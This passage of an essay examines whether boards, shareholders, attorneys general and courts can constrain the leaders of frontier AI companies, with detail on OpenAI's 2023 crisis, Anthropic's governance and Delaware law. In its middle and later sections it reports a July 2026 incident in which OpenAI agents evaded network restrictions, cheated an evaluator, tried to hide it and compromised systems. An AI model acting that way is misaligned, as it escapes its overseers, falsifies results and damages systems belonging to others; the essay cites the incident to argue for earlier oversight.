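# Can ordinary accountability mechanisms constrain the leaders of AI companies?

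## What does it mean for an AI company's leaders to be answerable?

A small number of companies, known in the field as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. At each, a few executives, controlling founders and directors decide what the company trains, how it uses the result and what it sells. On paper, these leaders face the same checks as the heads of banks or drug makers. Boards can dismiss them, shareholders can sue them, agencies can demand their documents, prosecutors can charge them with crimes, legislatures can restrict their products, and their own engineers can quit. These checks are usually called accountability. Scholars developed the concept mainly for ministers and civil servants, and most of it, though not quite all, also applies to companies.

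### Explaining and facing consequences

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the public administration professor Mark Bovens, gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is whoever receives the account, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist.

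Transparency alone fails this test, because publishing a document does not put anyone in particular in a position to question it. A safety report on a developer's website is useful evidence for a forum, but it becomes part of an accountability relationship only when somebody can question the people behind it and impose consequences based on their answers. Public consultation also fails, because the people consulted do not judge the leaders or impose consequences on them.

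Bovens defines consequences fairly broadly. A consequence only has to be possible, so the forum need not punish anyone. It can be a fine, a forced resignation, a veto over the decision, or the ordeal of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. Someone other than the forum can also impose it. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Similarly, a legislative committee that gets a damaging answer from a chief executive cannot dismiss him, but the directors watching the hearing perhaps can.

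The political scientist Andreas Schedler, in *¿Qué es la rendición de cuentas?*, divides accountability into answerability, the duty to inform others about one's decisions and give reasons for them, and enforcement, the capacity to punish those who violate their duties. He calls answerability without enforcement "accountability light". His starkest example is Nigeria between 1979 and 1983, where a code of conduct required officials to declare their assets. The bureau that was supposed to check the declarations never had enough staff, and the tribunal that was supposed to punish violations was never set up because the legislature didn't pass the necessary law. Corruption reached extreme levels, and public disgust helped bring on the coup of 1983.

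Bovens and Schedler disagree about whether accountability requires a penalty. Bovens requires at least the possibility of one. Schedler would count it as a narrow sort of accountability when central bankers explain their decisions but face no penalty, or when angry crowds demand a resignation but want no explanation. The stricter usage is more helpful for AI companies because their leaders already explain themselves a great deal in essays, interviews and technical reports. Answerability here therefore means the duty to explain and justify, and accountability means that duty plus consequences.

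Leaders can also face consequences without any explanation. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas took no position on whether the firing was right, but they objected that the four directors who fired him had given employees and everyone else only the vaguest reasons. They thought the board's lack of legitimacy was one reason its decision was so easily reversed.

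It also matters whom the leaders answer to. *Institutionalizing Horizontal Accountability* (Waldrauch 1998), a summary of a 1997 conference, reports the political scientist Marc Plattner's remark that accountability is morally neutral, since an official can be accountable to a tyrant. In a milder corporate case, a chief executive might answer scrupulously to investors who want faster releases, and leave everyone else worse protected. Bovens uses the term "the problem of many eyes" for the general difficulty that different forums judge the same conduct by different standards.

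### Two chains that meet at the top

Economists and political scientists analyse these relationships as principal-agent problems. A principal delegates a task to an agent who knows more about the work and has somewhat different interests. Because the principal cannot watch everything, the agent has some freedom to pursue his own interests. Bovens describes parliamentary democracy as a chain of such relationships. Voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each agent must account to the principal who delegated the task. Representatives and ministers are therefore both agents and principals.

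*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes the same nested dependence in frontier AI. Society relies on governments, governments on laboratories, boards on executives, and users on developers. In each relationship, the people who decide may know more than those who depend on them, and may have stronger reasons to proceed than to pause.

An AI company's leaders belong to two chains of accountability, a corporate one that runs from shareholders to directors to executives to engineers, and a public one that runs from citizens to governments to companies. No electorate or ministry delegated the building of advanced AI to OpenAI, so the company is not the government's agent in the way a civil servant is. The government's power over it comes from law. Bovens makes the same observation about courts, which are forums that can call people to account without being principals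 that delegated work to them. In practice a court can punish a company for breaking a rule, but it cannot dismiss a chief executive for poor judgement. Directors can, but they answer to shareholders, who mostly want their money back with a profit.

Some scholars insist that whoever calls for an account must rank above whoever gives it, which would rule out employees as a forum. Ackerman (2004), in *Accountability & Society*, a concept paper for a World Bank workshop, argues that people can punish someone they don't outrank. On that view, engineers can hold a chief executive to account for as long as he needs them.

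It is also hard to know whom to blame, because decisions in large organisations pass through many people and committees, and outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and lists four ways around it: a forum can treat the organisation itself as the actor, make the person at the top answer for everything, hold any member responsible for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. The choice matters for AI companies because a fine on a very rich company may cost the executives who made the decision nothing. Pursuing individuals instead brings back the difficulty of proving what each of them knew and did.

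### The people and their decisions

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI under a board that Bret Taylor chairs, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the commercial company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs its board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, elects a majority of the directors, while a company belonging to the seven co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet, so he answers to Alphabet's executives and directors and has no public shareholders of his own. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive,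 holds most of its votes through a special class of shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likens Anthropic's share structure to this kind of arrangement. xAI now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. His shares let him control the election of the whole board, according to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

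The last two cases bend the corporate chain into a loop, because the executive chooses the directors who supervise him.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that releasing a model to customers is the last of what may be hundreds of decisions. Public attention goes mostly to the release, but before it, somebody chose to start a training run of a certain size, picked the environments in which the model learned, decided which tests to run and classed certain incidents as minor. The most important decisions concern training, internal deployment (the company's own use of a model, before or without public release), release, and the safeguards around all three.

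Internal deployment is the easiest of the four to overlook, but the July 2026 incident shows why it matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN panel's brief, report that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The agents also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Because this happened during testing, a check that begins at release would have come too late.

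### The levers

A lever is a specific power by which one party can make a company's leaders explain, change course, pay or leave. Levers differ in their consequences and in when they can be used, and some theorists disagree about the timing. Bovens holds that accountability is retrospective by nature, although people who expect a bad verdict often adjust beforehand. Ackerman thinks a forum can just as well question a plan, and he cites the American rule that agencies must justify new regulations, in court if necessary, before the regulations take effect.

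For AI, it is more useful to ask whether scrutiny comes before or after the harm than whether it comes before or after the decision, as Bovens does. A regulator who examines a model a week after launch is acting after the decision to release it, but may still be early enough to prevent damage.

| Lever | Who holds it | When it usually acts | What it threatens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissal | Directors, and whoever elects them | Before harm if directors learn enough in time, otherwise after | Office |
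| Shareholder votes and lawsuits | Investors | Mostly after | Office, money |
| Enforcement of a company's stated mission | Attorneys general; sometimes donors or shareholders | Before, as conditions on a reorganisation; after, in court | Money, permission to operate |
| Subpoenas, civil investigative demands (similar orders that an agency issues before any lawsuit) and hearings | Agencies, courts, legislatures | Mostly after | Reputation |
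| Civil liability | Injured people, states | After | Money |
| Criminal prosecution | Prosecutors | After | Liberty |
| Licences, orders and export controls | Regulators, the executive branch | Before or after | Permission to operate |
| Elections and legislation | Voters, legislators | Before as rules, after as punishment; slow either way | Permission to operate, money |
| Refusal to work, resignation, whistleblowing | Engineers and other employees | Before or after | Reputation, money |
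| Withholding funds, custom or computing power | Investors, customers, suppliers | Before or after | Money |

Accountability mechanisms that act after harm can still prevent it if leaders fear being punished. Schedler notes that deterrence depends on the chances of both detection and adequate punishment, so a severe penalty that nobody expects to suffer achieves little. He adds that the usual penalties in politics are exposure and removal from office, while fines and prison are exceptional. A founder who controls his own board has little reason to fear removal, so deterrence depends largely on exposure unless a court or a regulator steps in.

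A more serious limit of deterrence is that some decisions cannot be reversed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that meaningful control over such decisions exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain them beforehand. If a disaster causes harm that money cannot repair, a lawsuit does little for the victims.

### What a lever needs in order to work

Rosenbacke and colleagues name four things that people need to stop a dangerous system in practice: information, authority, independence and time. These four also work well as tests of any lever in the table. We should also test whether the leaders still depend on something the lever's holder can withhold.

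Information means knowing roughly what the leaders know, or being able to find out. Authority means having the legal power to act on that information. An outside evaluator with a desk at the company and a right to publish has plenty of information but little authority.

Independence is harder to define. Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), they ask that an overseer be able to bind the company, that the company be unable to take back the overseer's funding, and that the overseer control its own membership. The first condition concerns authority rather than independence. The other two address the practical question of whether the leaders can get rid of the people checking them.

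Time here means how long people have to act on a warning before acting stops making a difference. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Even with full access, they took about two months, and an outsider would probably have needed longer.

Dependence is the condition people most easily take for granted. Threats work on leaders who need capital, customers, staff, a licence or their own jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues assume this dependence when they predict that a laboratory will answer questions once funds refuse to invest in it, hospitals refuse to buy from it and governments refuse to license it. A company that could do without a particular group would presumably have less reason to listen to it.

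Bank supervision combines the five conditions. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a supervisor that sits inside the bank and sees its business at first hand. It can ask a question, then issue a warning, then an order. It can also freeze a product, block a dividend, demand more capital or, as the most severe step, withdraw the licence, which puts the bank out of business. The state or a levy funds the supervisor, so the bank cannot cut off its funding after an unwelcome finding. The supervisor uses its milder powers constantly and early, while problems are still small.

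The same example shows that meeting the conditions, at least on paper, does not guarantee success. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. FINMA said afterwards that its toolkit needed strengthening, which suggests it lacked authority, but it may instead have lacked the will. In the discussions that Waldrauch summarised, the political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell included willingness in his definition of agencies that check other parts of the state, which must be "legally enabled and empowered, and factually willing and able". Overseers can also depend on the companies they oversee. Closing a bank that a national economy relies on is frightening, and a government that has come to rely on an AI company's models might hesitate in the same way.

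### Whether AI is a different case

People who study these companies disagree about whether such conditions will continue to hold for them. One side expects ordinary institutions to cope because they have adapted to powerful, technically difficult industries before, though usually late and often after a disaster. Yoshino and Lemos hold a version of this view. They want new oversight bodies and find legislation slow, but they regard the problem of constraining private power as "fundamentally the same" as the one social media posed. Rosenbacke and colleagues support this side by cataloguing fifty older mechanisms, from the referee to the bank supervisor, most of which began as a single rule. The other side holds that advanced AI removes what those institutions depend on, above all the time to react and the leaders' need for other people's work, money and consent. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede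 part of this, since every mechanism in their catalogue dealt with something slower than frontier AI, within one country, and with harms that people could mostly undo. Both sides could be right, because existing institutions could be adequate for the companies of 2026 and inadequate for the same companies a few years later. The disagreement would then be largely about how capable AI has to become before these institutions can no longer constrain the companies, and how soon that will happen.

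## Who can dismiss the head of an AI company?

Dismissal is the most direct way to constrain a chief executive, and company law makes it simple. A majority of the directors can vote to dismiss the chief executive at once, usually without having to prove misconduct. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the standard arrangement, in which the board selects and oversees the leadership team, which hires and manages everybody else. Shareholders don't vote on who runs the company, but they elect the directors, every year at most large American companies. If the directors keep a chief executive the shareholders want gone, the shareholders can vote them out, so the final power belongs to whoever elects the directors.

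In an ordinary company each share carries one vote, so a founder who keeps selling shares to raise money eventually loses control of the board. Dual-class shares prevent this by giving founders shares with many votes each, commonly ten, while the public buys shares with one vote or none. If one person or group holds more than half of the votes for electing directors, American stock exchanges treat the business as a "controlled company" and excuse it from some of their usual rules, such as those requiring a majority of independent directors and an independent committee to nominate candidates for the board.

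### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial company, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. Investors in the commercial company, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote on who served on the board. The board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired it; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four directors could lawfully dismiss Altman.

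On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. Their public statement gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the directors to take Altman back. The directors instead appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, their second in three days. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

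On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. By late Tuesday the directors had agreed to Altman's return. Only D'Angelo, of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, kept his seat. He was joined on the new board by Bret Taylor, as chair, and the economist Larry Summers. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that people still dispute what drove the dismissal, although an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety.

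The directors' formal power failed because the employees could leave. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff, and Microsoft's offer meant they could resign and continue similar work under the same boss. The directors could have kept their seats, but the company would have had almost no staff left. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

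The other lesson is that the board failed to explain itself, as Landemore and Tasioulas complained. The employees' letter supports this reading, since it protested that the directors had never backed their allegations with written evidence. So does the review, by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI's summary of it, from March 2024, accepted that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but noted that they had moved quickly, without warning important partners, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. (Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the settlement, oversaw the review, so it deserves some caution on the question of who was at fault.)

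The lessons are compatible, and one episode can't settle which is right. A detailed case on the first day might have kept some employees from signing. But it would not have changed Microsoft's interests or the value of the employees' shares, so I doubt it would have been enough on its own.

### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, almost exactly three years after the OpenAI crisis. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust slightly predates that crisis, but the company added the founders' special voting rights only for the listing. The charter now provides for five classes of stock. The holders of two of these classes decide who sits on the board, and each of the two consists of a single share with no claim on profits.

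The trust holds the Class T share, which has no expiry date and lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. It has seats for five trustees, who are not supposed to have a financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg lists four in October 2026: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore influence the company mainly by choosing directors.

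A company called Founder LLC holds the Class F share. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. The members decide by majority how to vote it, so any four of the seven control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The Amodei siblings therefore need two other members to vote with them.

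If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's votes, so the public in effect decides. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. The founders can also name a confidential, ranked list of successors, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). Outsiders may therefore not know who would inherit a say in the controlling vote.

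Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together never more than 49.9% of the total. The prospectus warns that these investors generally cannot affect any stockholder vote or board election "regardless of how they vote". Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, hold mainly Class N shares, which normally have no votes. (Microsoft also had no votes at OpenAI in 2023, but its offer helped to reverse the board's decision.) Employees other than the co-founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

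Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the trust elects most of its board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report republished by KSL, reports that Anthropic has used that status to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating and governance committee. An ordinary listed company would have to keep someone in her position off that committee.

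### Who can overrule the trust?

The trust's power over the board has always had an exception. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required share would rise over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-checked summary of an older charter, puts one of the thresholds at 85% of the voting power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked.

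Others thought the exception was the best part of the design. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call it a "kill switch" and warn against giving a company's mission to guardians whom investors cannot remove. Their example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept authority over its social mission after Unilever bought the company. They argue that the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what the mission required. They think Anthropic is much less likely than OpenAI to suffer such a collapse because a supermajority of stockholders could terminate the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, as they write in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026).

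That analysis dates from May 2026, and the rules have changed since. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor loops (2026) found nothing in the charter Anthropic adopted in September that let stockholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. In October, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, from a close reading of the prospectus, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

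If Mowshowitz is right, insiders can now do what previously took a supermajority of stockholders. The change would also give Anthropic's employees a formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees exercised by threatening to resign. If the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive and most of the founders objected, employees could vote with the founders to reverse the decision, without needing a job offer from a rival.

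### Which combinations could remove Dario Amodei?

The table lists the possibilities, assuming that all seven directors are in place, that a simple majority of them can dismiss the chief executive, and that the trustees also decide by majority. Amodei holds one of the three seats that the trust does not fill and would presumably vote to keep his job.

| Who acts together | While the founders' share exists | After it expires |
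| --- | --- | --- |
| The four directors elected by the trust | Can dismiss him | Can dismiss his successor |
| The trustees, if those four directors refuse | Can replace them with directors who will | Can do the same |
| Two of the trust's four directors, plus the two others who are not the chief executive | Can dismiss him | Can dismiss his successor |
| Four or more founders, without the trust | Cannot, because they fill only three seats | Cannot |
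| All the public shareholders, without the trust | Cannot, and they influence three seats only if the founders deadlock | Cannot, because they fill only three seats |
| Founders and employees | Probably can, by overruling the trust first | Probably cannot, because the founders' special vote is gone |

The trustees have the most power in both columns because they need nobody else's agreement. The founders' departure wouldn't give the public control of the company, either. KSL reports that once the Class F share is gone, the directors will be divided into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies once commonly used to resist hostile takeovers. Shareholders who wanted a new chief executive might then wait years to fill even their minority of the seats, and they would still have to persuade one of the trust's directors.

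A vacancy can deprive the trust's directors of a majority. Jay Kreps, one of those directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, according to loops. With six directors sitting, the trust's three fall one short of a majority unless Amodei stays out of the vote. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties, except where he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would over his own dismissal. Losing the job wouldn't by itself take Amodei off the board, because the founders' share, not the trust's, carries the right to fill his seat.

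It is less clear that the trustees would ever use this power. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped pick the first ones. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems fair given that its members in October came from global health, foreign policy, economics and physics.

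The directors also need to hear about a dangerous decision before executives carry it out. Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to let the board decide whether to release a powerful but risky model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The law professors Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require every AI startup to have one. Such a committee would give some directors a clear reason to ask about safety, although they would still rely heavily on management for the answers.

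### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

At Meta, nobody can dismiss the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, against his will. He owns less than 15% of the shares but has more than half of the votes, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). Benzinga puts his share of the votes at about 60%. He can therefore outvote all other shareholders combined. Meta's directors could lawfully vote him out, but he could then replace them and have the new board reappoint him.

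Elon Musk's shares also protect him from dismissal at SpaceX, which owns xAI. An unhappy xAI investor who received SpaceX stock can sell it or complain, but cannot gather a majority of votes without him.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is different because its controlling founders no longer run it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold slightly more than half of the votes, but neither has a majority alone, so they can impose a change on the board only if they agree. The board can dismiss Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Pichai can replace Demis Hassabis like any other division head. Hassabis therefore has the most conventional job of the people who lead the main AI developers. At OpenAI, the nonprofit foundation has been able to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company since the reorganisation of October 2025, so Altman has no block of votes to protect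 him either.

On paper, Amodei is much easier to dismiss than Zuckerberg or Musk. Like Zuckerberg, he is secure against public shareholders, but he shares his controlling vote with six other people, and even all seven together choose only a minority of the directors.

### Is it good to protect leaders from shareholders?

The argument for insulating a company's leaders from shareholders is that it lets them accept losses for the sake of safety. Suppose a chief executive holds back a profitable model for six months because its safety tests went badly. Customers move to a rival and the share price falls. Directors who need shareholders' votes might then look for a chief executive who would release the model, while insulated directors can accept the loss. Anthropic makes a version of this argument, describing its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". As a public benefit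 corporation, it must in any case weigh investors' returns against its stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

Insulation lets leaders put safety first, but they may use that freedom for something else. Based on the prospectus, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reports that the company won't unilaterally slow the development of its most advanced models, on the grounds that the whole industry would have to slow down. If he is right, a founder-controlled Anthropic may behave much like a company that answers to its investors, at least while its rivals don't slow down.

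When shareholders can't dismiss a company's leaders, the public also loses some protection. Shareholders mostly care about money, but fraud, recklessness and large legal bills cost them money, so they sometimes want to remove the same people the public would. At Meta and SpaceX, nobody inside the company can do this in the shareholders' place. At Anthropic the trust can, so the trustees' independence and diligence matter more than they would if shareholders could also step in.

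Research on dual-class firms gives some support to each side. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is evidence that founder control doesn't generally ruin companies, but it isn't strong evidence that founder control helps them, because founders of unusually promising companies can insist on keeping the votes and investors will still want the shares. In 2025, 41% of all American listings had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

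Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009) that as insiders' share of the votes rises above their share of ownership, chief executives receive higher pay and managers more often make acquisitions that destroy shareholder value.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own about a tenth of the company but cast just over half of the general votes. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, by Lichtenberg's account, and 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the votes. On the usual theory, people in that position have little financial reason to protect the company's value. The pledge would also leave them with less to gain personally from a hasty release, which is presumably its aim. None of these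 studies measures harm to anyone other than shareholders, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

Even a leader with most of the votes may have to resign if the company needs money. Adam Neumann, the founder of the office-rental company WeWork, controlled a majority of its votes in September 2019, but he resigned as chief executive after its planned listing collapsed, because WeWork needed new funds and its backers wanted him out. Anthropic is in a far stronger financial position. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand at the time of its filing, out of $141 billion raised, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. As long as Anthropic needs outside money to meet those commitments, investors can refuse to provide it, even if they cannot outvote the founders.

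## Can shareholders, donors or attorneys general enforce a company's mission?

Investors who can't outvote a company's leaders can still sue them. If a charity is involved, a state attorney general can also sue, and occasionally a donor can. What they can win depends on what legal duties the leaders have, and to whom. Delaware law matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are Delaware corporations.

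### What directors and officers owe

Fiduciary duties are the obligations of people who manage property for others. Directors and officers have two main ones. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own.

Courts enforce the duty of care very lightly. Under the business judgement rule, a judge presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in what they honestly thought was the company's interest. A plaintiff who can't rebut that presumption usually loses, however badly the decision turned out. If a board read a safety report, debated it for an afternoon and approved the release of a model that then did serious damage, the directors would almost certainly win in court. Even grossly negligent directors would probably owe no damages, because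 Delaware law lets a company's charter excuse them from paying for carelessness, and most large companies' charters do. The law doesn't let charters excuse disloyalty, so nearly every serious claim for damages has to allege it.

Self-dealing is the familiar form of disloyalty. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company's 2025 reorganisation, points to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Such a contract can be lawful if disinterested directors approve it knowing about the conflict. If someone sued over it, the court would consider whether OpenAI got a fair deal, not whether its models are safe.

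Shareholders can't use directors' fiduciary duties to protect everyone else. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Meta shareholder argued that the directors should weigh the harm Meta does to the wider economy, since most investors own shares in many companies. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2024, holding that directors serve shareholders as owners of that one company.

### Ignoring a known danger

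Directors can also breach their duty of loyalty by failing to monitor the company. The leading case, from 1996, concerned Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings problems to their notice. He called a claim that they failed to do so "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Under the test that Delaware's Supreme Court later adopted, plaintiffs must show that the directors either made no such effort or consciously ignored the problems the system revealed. Proving that the board supervised badly isn't enough, because the directors must have known they weren't doing their job.

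*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims somewhat easier to bring. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for receiving such reports. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, reasoning that the board of a company with one main product must monitor that product's safety. In a 2023 case involving McDonald's, the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, who must look for warning signs in their own area and report them upwards. The same court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings about sexual harassment that reached them.

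Most oversight claims still fail early. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so they must first persuade a judge that the board can't fairly decide whether to sue. They need specific facts to do this, before they can question anyone under oath. Since 2025, Delaware has mostly limited the records they can demand to formal ones such as board minutes. Holding a short safety briefing every quarter and recording it in the minutes therefore makes a claim against the board much less likely to succeed.

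Courts also distinguish between breaking the law and taking a business risk. Shareholders of the software company SolarWinds sued after Russian hackers compromised its products in 2020, alleging that the directors had hardly discussed cybersecurity. The court dismissed the suit in 2022, largely because the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors knowingly let the company break the law. By contrast, an oversight case against Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders reached trial in 2025 because shareholders could point to a Federal Trade Commission order on privacy that the company had allegedly violated. The defendants settled on the second day of the trial.

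A strong claim against an AI company would therefore need a specific legal duty and written evidence that warnings reached the people in charge. Plaintiffs could easily show that safety is central to the business, since the companies constantly say so. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, creates one such duty by penalising developers that break their own published safety frameworks. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocates critical of OpenAI's reorganisation, found that OpenAI had written a narrower framework to comply with SB 53. OpenAI's promise to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical capabilities appears only in its older, voluntary framework. The narrower framework also applies mostly to released models, so it might not cover the July 2026 incident, which involved agents still in internal testing.

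Otherwise, the incident looks like a possible basis for an oversight claim. According to the same coalition, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and by 7 July OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations. These facts would better support a claim against an officer who saw the warnings than one against the directors, because it isn't publicly known whether any warning reached the board.

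### The duty to balance

OpenAI's commercial company, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' returns, its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The statute doesn't rank the three. Directors meet their legal duty to balance them if they were informed and disinterested and if a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved the decision. This standard protects a board from investors who complain that caution cost them money, but it gives almost as much protection to a board that puts profit ahead of caution.

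Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (Associated Press, May 2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so investors would have needed about $17 billion of its shares together. At Anthropic, which is now listed, $2 million is enough, and a mid-sized pension fund could easily qualify. OpenAI's planned listing would lower its threshold to the same amount. Motive is the more lasting obstacle, because people who own that much stock usually bought it to make money. Members of the public have no claim, because under the statute directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit.

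### The restructuring agreements

Under charity law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This role gave Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta a say when OpenAI proposed in 2024 to free its commercial company from the nonprofit's control. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and her review took more than a year. Bonta investigated for about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

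OpenAI gave up the separation under pressure from both. In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan, on conditions known as the restructuring agreements. OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General's Office (2025) shows how the arrangement works.

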